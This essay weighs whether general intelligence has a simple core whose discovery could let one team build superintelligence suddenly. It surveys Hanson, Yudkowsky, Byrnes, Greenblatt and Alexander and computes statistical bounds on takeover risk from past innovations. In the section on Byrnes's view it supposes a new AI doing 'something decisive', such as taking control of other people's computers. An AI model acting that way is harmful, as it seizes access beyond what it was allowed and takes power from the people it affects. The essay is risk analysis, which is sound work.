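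### A mind made of many tools

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that most of the value of tools comes from specific tools rather than general ones. He thinks this is true of what people learn at school and at work, and of what gives one company or country an advantage over another. If intelligence is also a collection of specific tools, most innovations will improve only a small part of it.

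For the same reason, he doubts that success at one impressive task means machines will soon succeed at the rest. He recalled that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. In 2019 he also doubted that researchers could reproduce everything an insect does, even with as much computing power as an insect, because insects handle many small, messy problems reliably.

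Hanson suggested that people expect intelligence to have a simple essence because they picture it as academic brilliance. They think of the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that his mind was better than other people's in about five ways, rather than 100,000. If there were only five, each would have to be large. Hanson prefers to look at animals, companies and countries, which compete mostly through many small advantages.

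This may explain why some people believe in a simple core, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Hanson added that citations in mathematics, where a few elegant results seem to matter most, follow the same distribution as in other fields. This supports his argument only if citations reflect the size of advances, which is doubtful.

Hanson also said a believer might explain the record by supposing that researchers have found only small advances because they have not yet reached the "mother lode". He did not offer this as his own view, but it is an important concession, because no list of past discoveries can rule out a mother lode that nobody has reached. He asked why anyone should think intelligence is simple enough to have one. He said he would be influenced by important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains, or by big innovations that greatly improved a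 system's performance. The Transformer is a fair candidate for such an innovation.

### The case for a simple core

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that human-level AI was about ten insights away. He bases his belief in a simple core of intelligence largely on the human brain. The brain can do many things it did not evolve to do, so he infers that it uses some general method and does not need a separate tool for each task.

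Yudkowsky developed the case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and summarized one of its arguments in the announcement, *New report*. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains should evolve to be larger only when the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing, which suggests to Yudkowsky that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's algorithms were improving. But Hanson's account of human origins, in which people accumulated knowledge through culture, would also predict growing brains, because there was more and more to learn.

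Some people doubt that any such core remains to be discovered. A commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* wrote that "there is no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock", and compared intelligence to computation. A machine needs very little to be a general-purpose computer. Even one with a single kind of instruction can compute anything that other computers can, given enough time and memory. If general intelligence also requires very little, AI may already have it, and the remaining progress could consist of many small improvements.

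Hanson and Yudkowsky could also both be right about different things. A mind may contain thousands of skills and still have learned them all by one simple method. Language models are roughly like this, since they learn grammar, chemistry and programming through the same training procedure. Hanson's examples, from school lessons to company know-how, are mostly things that people have learned, so we can't infer from them how many ideas it takes to build something that learns.

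### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, set out a detailed version of the simple-core view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a small group to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, with almost no warning. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think the AI would have to improve itself first. His argument has five premises:

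1. Large language models will never become superintelligent, but a different kind of learning algorithm will.
2. That algorithm is fairly simple. Byrnes regards the human cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, and the same design invented farming, computers and rockets.
3. It needs little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. For GPT-4, a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP.
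4. Once the new approach does anything impressive, it needs only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. Byrnes contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models.
5. This last stage takes two years at most, and could take almost no time if a single training run goes all the way.

Byrnes defends the fourth premise, the most unusual one, by comparing two ways of learning. Language models become capable quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to passing human level would already have kept such a system from doing useful intellectual work. It would therefore look unimpressive until it was nearly finished, and engineers could then enlarge, speed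 up and copy it.

Byrnes doesn't defend the first premise in the post, and expects events to settle it fairly soon. He also concedes that the usual reference class counts against his view, since technologies with enormous profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. His exceptions are Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. But only nuclear chain reactions changed the balance of power between countries, and they depended on decades of physics.

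The brain is better evidence that an insight is still missing. Nobody can explain how the cortex works or build a simulation that does what it does, so researchers must have something left to discover about learning. This doesn't show that the missing part is simple, or that they will find most of it at once.

### Would it arrive all at once?

One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it would not. Since every step in evolution has to be useful, the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 innovations that each helped a little. Researchers who had found a few of them might have a weak or very expensive human-level AI, and would still need a lot of work to find the rest. The commenter admitted that one of the 20 could supply most of the value. Another commenter pointed out that engineers who copy a finished machine piece by piece may copy the essential piece last.

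Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a simple algorithm is not necessarily quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet that core took years of research. He also expects the first versions of a new approach to be crude and to run on large clusters of processors, perhaps in combination with language models. He thinks someone would automate big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

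Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much more compute it takes to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. He put the gap at about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. AlphaGo Zero's results suggested a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that are matching top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at that rate closing the same gap would take about 40,000 times as much.

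If Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough to start with, though, a large company could supply 40,000 times as much computing power from data centers it already owns. Progress will look gradual if crude versions of the algorithm do valuable work on large clusters. But if the algorithm does nothing valuable until it is nearly complete, the hardware to scale it up will already exist.

Another commenter thought the Transformer's rivals were evidence against a hidden core. Several newer designs, including Mamba and an improved LSTM called xLSTM, match the Transformer but don't substantially exceed it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. However, these designs are all networks trained to predict text. Their similar results are a reason to expect little from the next design of that kind, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a different way of learning.

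Byrnes later looked for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that other changes to the core learning algorithm have gained less than 10x since the Transformer. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers quickly approach the limit of a new method, as his fourth premise requires.

The same post contains an example that fits Hanson's view better. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could combine 8x from better data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from optimizing the software for the hardware, so no single source dominates. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would not get its abilities from training data, so the largest of these gains would not apply to it.

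A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that Byrnes should also have counted training with human feedback and training to reason, because a small model trained in these ways can match a much larger model that wasn't. If these methods count, researchers kept finding large gains for years after the Transformer, which makes a quick finish less likely.

### How soon, and how large

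It is one question how likely such an insight is, and another how large a jump it would cause. The blogger Scott Alexander mostly addresses the timing in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He is answering people who feel safe because they think AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a change of approach as basic as the Transformer or deep learning. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a situation which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures fit this formula for the chance that the wait ends within the next s years:

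chance = s / (t + s)

The Transformer is nine years old, so by this reasoning an equally important discovery would have a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. A discovery as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, would have a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

The result depends heavily on which discovery we choose. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early form of neural network, from 1967. If AI needs something that fundamental, the formula takes about 20 years to reach a 25% chance. One commenter on Byrnes's post gave human-level AI about a 20% chance in the next decade even if current progress fizzled, partly because it now costs only about $200,000 to run roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Byrnes guesses that his new paradigm is 5 to 25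 years away. These forecasts are for the arrival of an insight or human-level AI. A local takeoff is less likely, unless every such arrival would cause one.

Alexander thinks a new paradigm will most likely take over where language models stop improving, with progress "going at the same rate". But two of his own observations suggest progress could be faster. Most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. He also expects leading laboratories to avoid new paradigms while the old one still works, and neglected ideas are the most likely to cause a jump in progress when somebody tries them.

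We can estimate how much the existing compute might matter by assuming that a new method improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers who adopted the new method at the amount of compute where it only matched the Transformer would see no jump. If they first tried it with 1,000 times that much compute, it would be about 14 times as efficient as the Transformer, and with a million times as much, about 200 times as efficient. Forethought treats this kind of scale dependence as weak evidence that we can't judge the size of future algorithmic progress from the past.

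Existing engineering could make the jump larger or smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Its final training run took 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek combined several techniques, and the most important ones work best at scale. A new method that can use such techniques would benefit from them immediately, but one that doesn't suit the chips and software that companies have tuned for Transformers would start at a disadvantage.

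Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train the new kind of AI once they know how. The first team's lead would therefore last only as long as it kept the method secret, unless its AI did something decisive in the meantime. Byrnes thinks the AI could, for example by taking control of other people's computers.

### What a record without a takeover can show

No modern innovation has let one team outgrow the rest of the world. To see how much this should reassure us, suppose that each of n independent innovations had the same chance p of causing such a takeover. The chance that none of them did is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

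(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 innovations without a takeover, the chance that the next one causes a takeover could still be as high as 3%. The bound for a single innovation depends enormously on the reference class:

| Reference class | Innovations | Upper bound for each innovation | Upper bound for the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
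| All innovations (US patents of listed companies, 1926–2010) | 1.8 million | 1 in 600,000 | 30% |
| Computing innovations since 1950 (invented count) | 1,000 | 0.3% | 33% |
| AI architectures and methods since 1950 (Alexander's landmarks) | 6 | 39% | 33% |

The 3/n approximation is too rough with only six cases, so the table gives the exact bound of 39%. The last column assumes that innovations keep arriving at their average pace.

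Switching from all innovations to AI landmarks raises the bound for a single innovation more than 200,000-fold but hardly changes the bound for the next decade, because a larger class has more cases still to come as well as more past cases. For a forecast about the next decade, the length of the record matters more than how finely we divide it. The rate at which landmarks appear also matters. Three of Alexander's six landmarks date from the past ten years, and if three more appear in the next ten, the bound for the decade rises to 78%.

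Like the other bounds, 30% is an upper limit rather than an estimate. It is the highest chance consistent with the record at this level of confidence, and the true chance may be close to zero. Someone who argues for a much lower figure needs a reason beyond the record, such as Hanson's view of what intelligence is made of.

Hanson can infer more from the record if he also relies on the shape of the distribution. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the chance that the next n innovations include one at least ten times as large as the typical largest of the first n is roughly 10^(−a). That is 1% if a is 2, about 6% if a is 1.2 and nearly 20% if a is 0.7. But this estimate assumes that the missing insight comes from the same distribution as the others, which Yudkowsky and Byrnes deny.

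The reference class also affects how large an advance we should consider normal. The most successful of the technology companies that Scherer and colleagues followed accounted for 15% of the value, while the Transformer accounted for 72% of the explained gain in language models. Someone who uses architectures as the reference class will therefore find a dominant advance much less surprising. But that class is tiny, and it is easy to choose it because it contains the Transformer. If we count the Transformer as the one very large advance among six architectures, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a new architecture will be another runs from 0.4% to 64%.

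A large class has the opposite problem, because most of its members could never have caused a takeover. IBM's patent on queuing for an airplane restroom adds one to n, but we learn nothing from it about general intelligence. If only 100 of the 1.8 million patents could have caused a takeover, the upper bound on each one's chance of doing so is 3% instead of 1 in 600,000. Many innovations also build on one another, so the effective number of independent cases is smaller than the count.

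A reader of Hanson's 2018 post on Overcoming Bias raised a similar problem about self-improvement. The reader had seen only a few inventions that helped produce further inventions, all with small effects, and asked how many we would need to see before believing that one could run away. If we had seen ten and none had run away, the chance that the next one would could still be as high as 26%.
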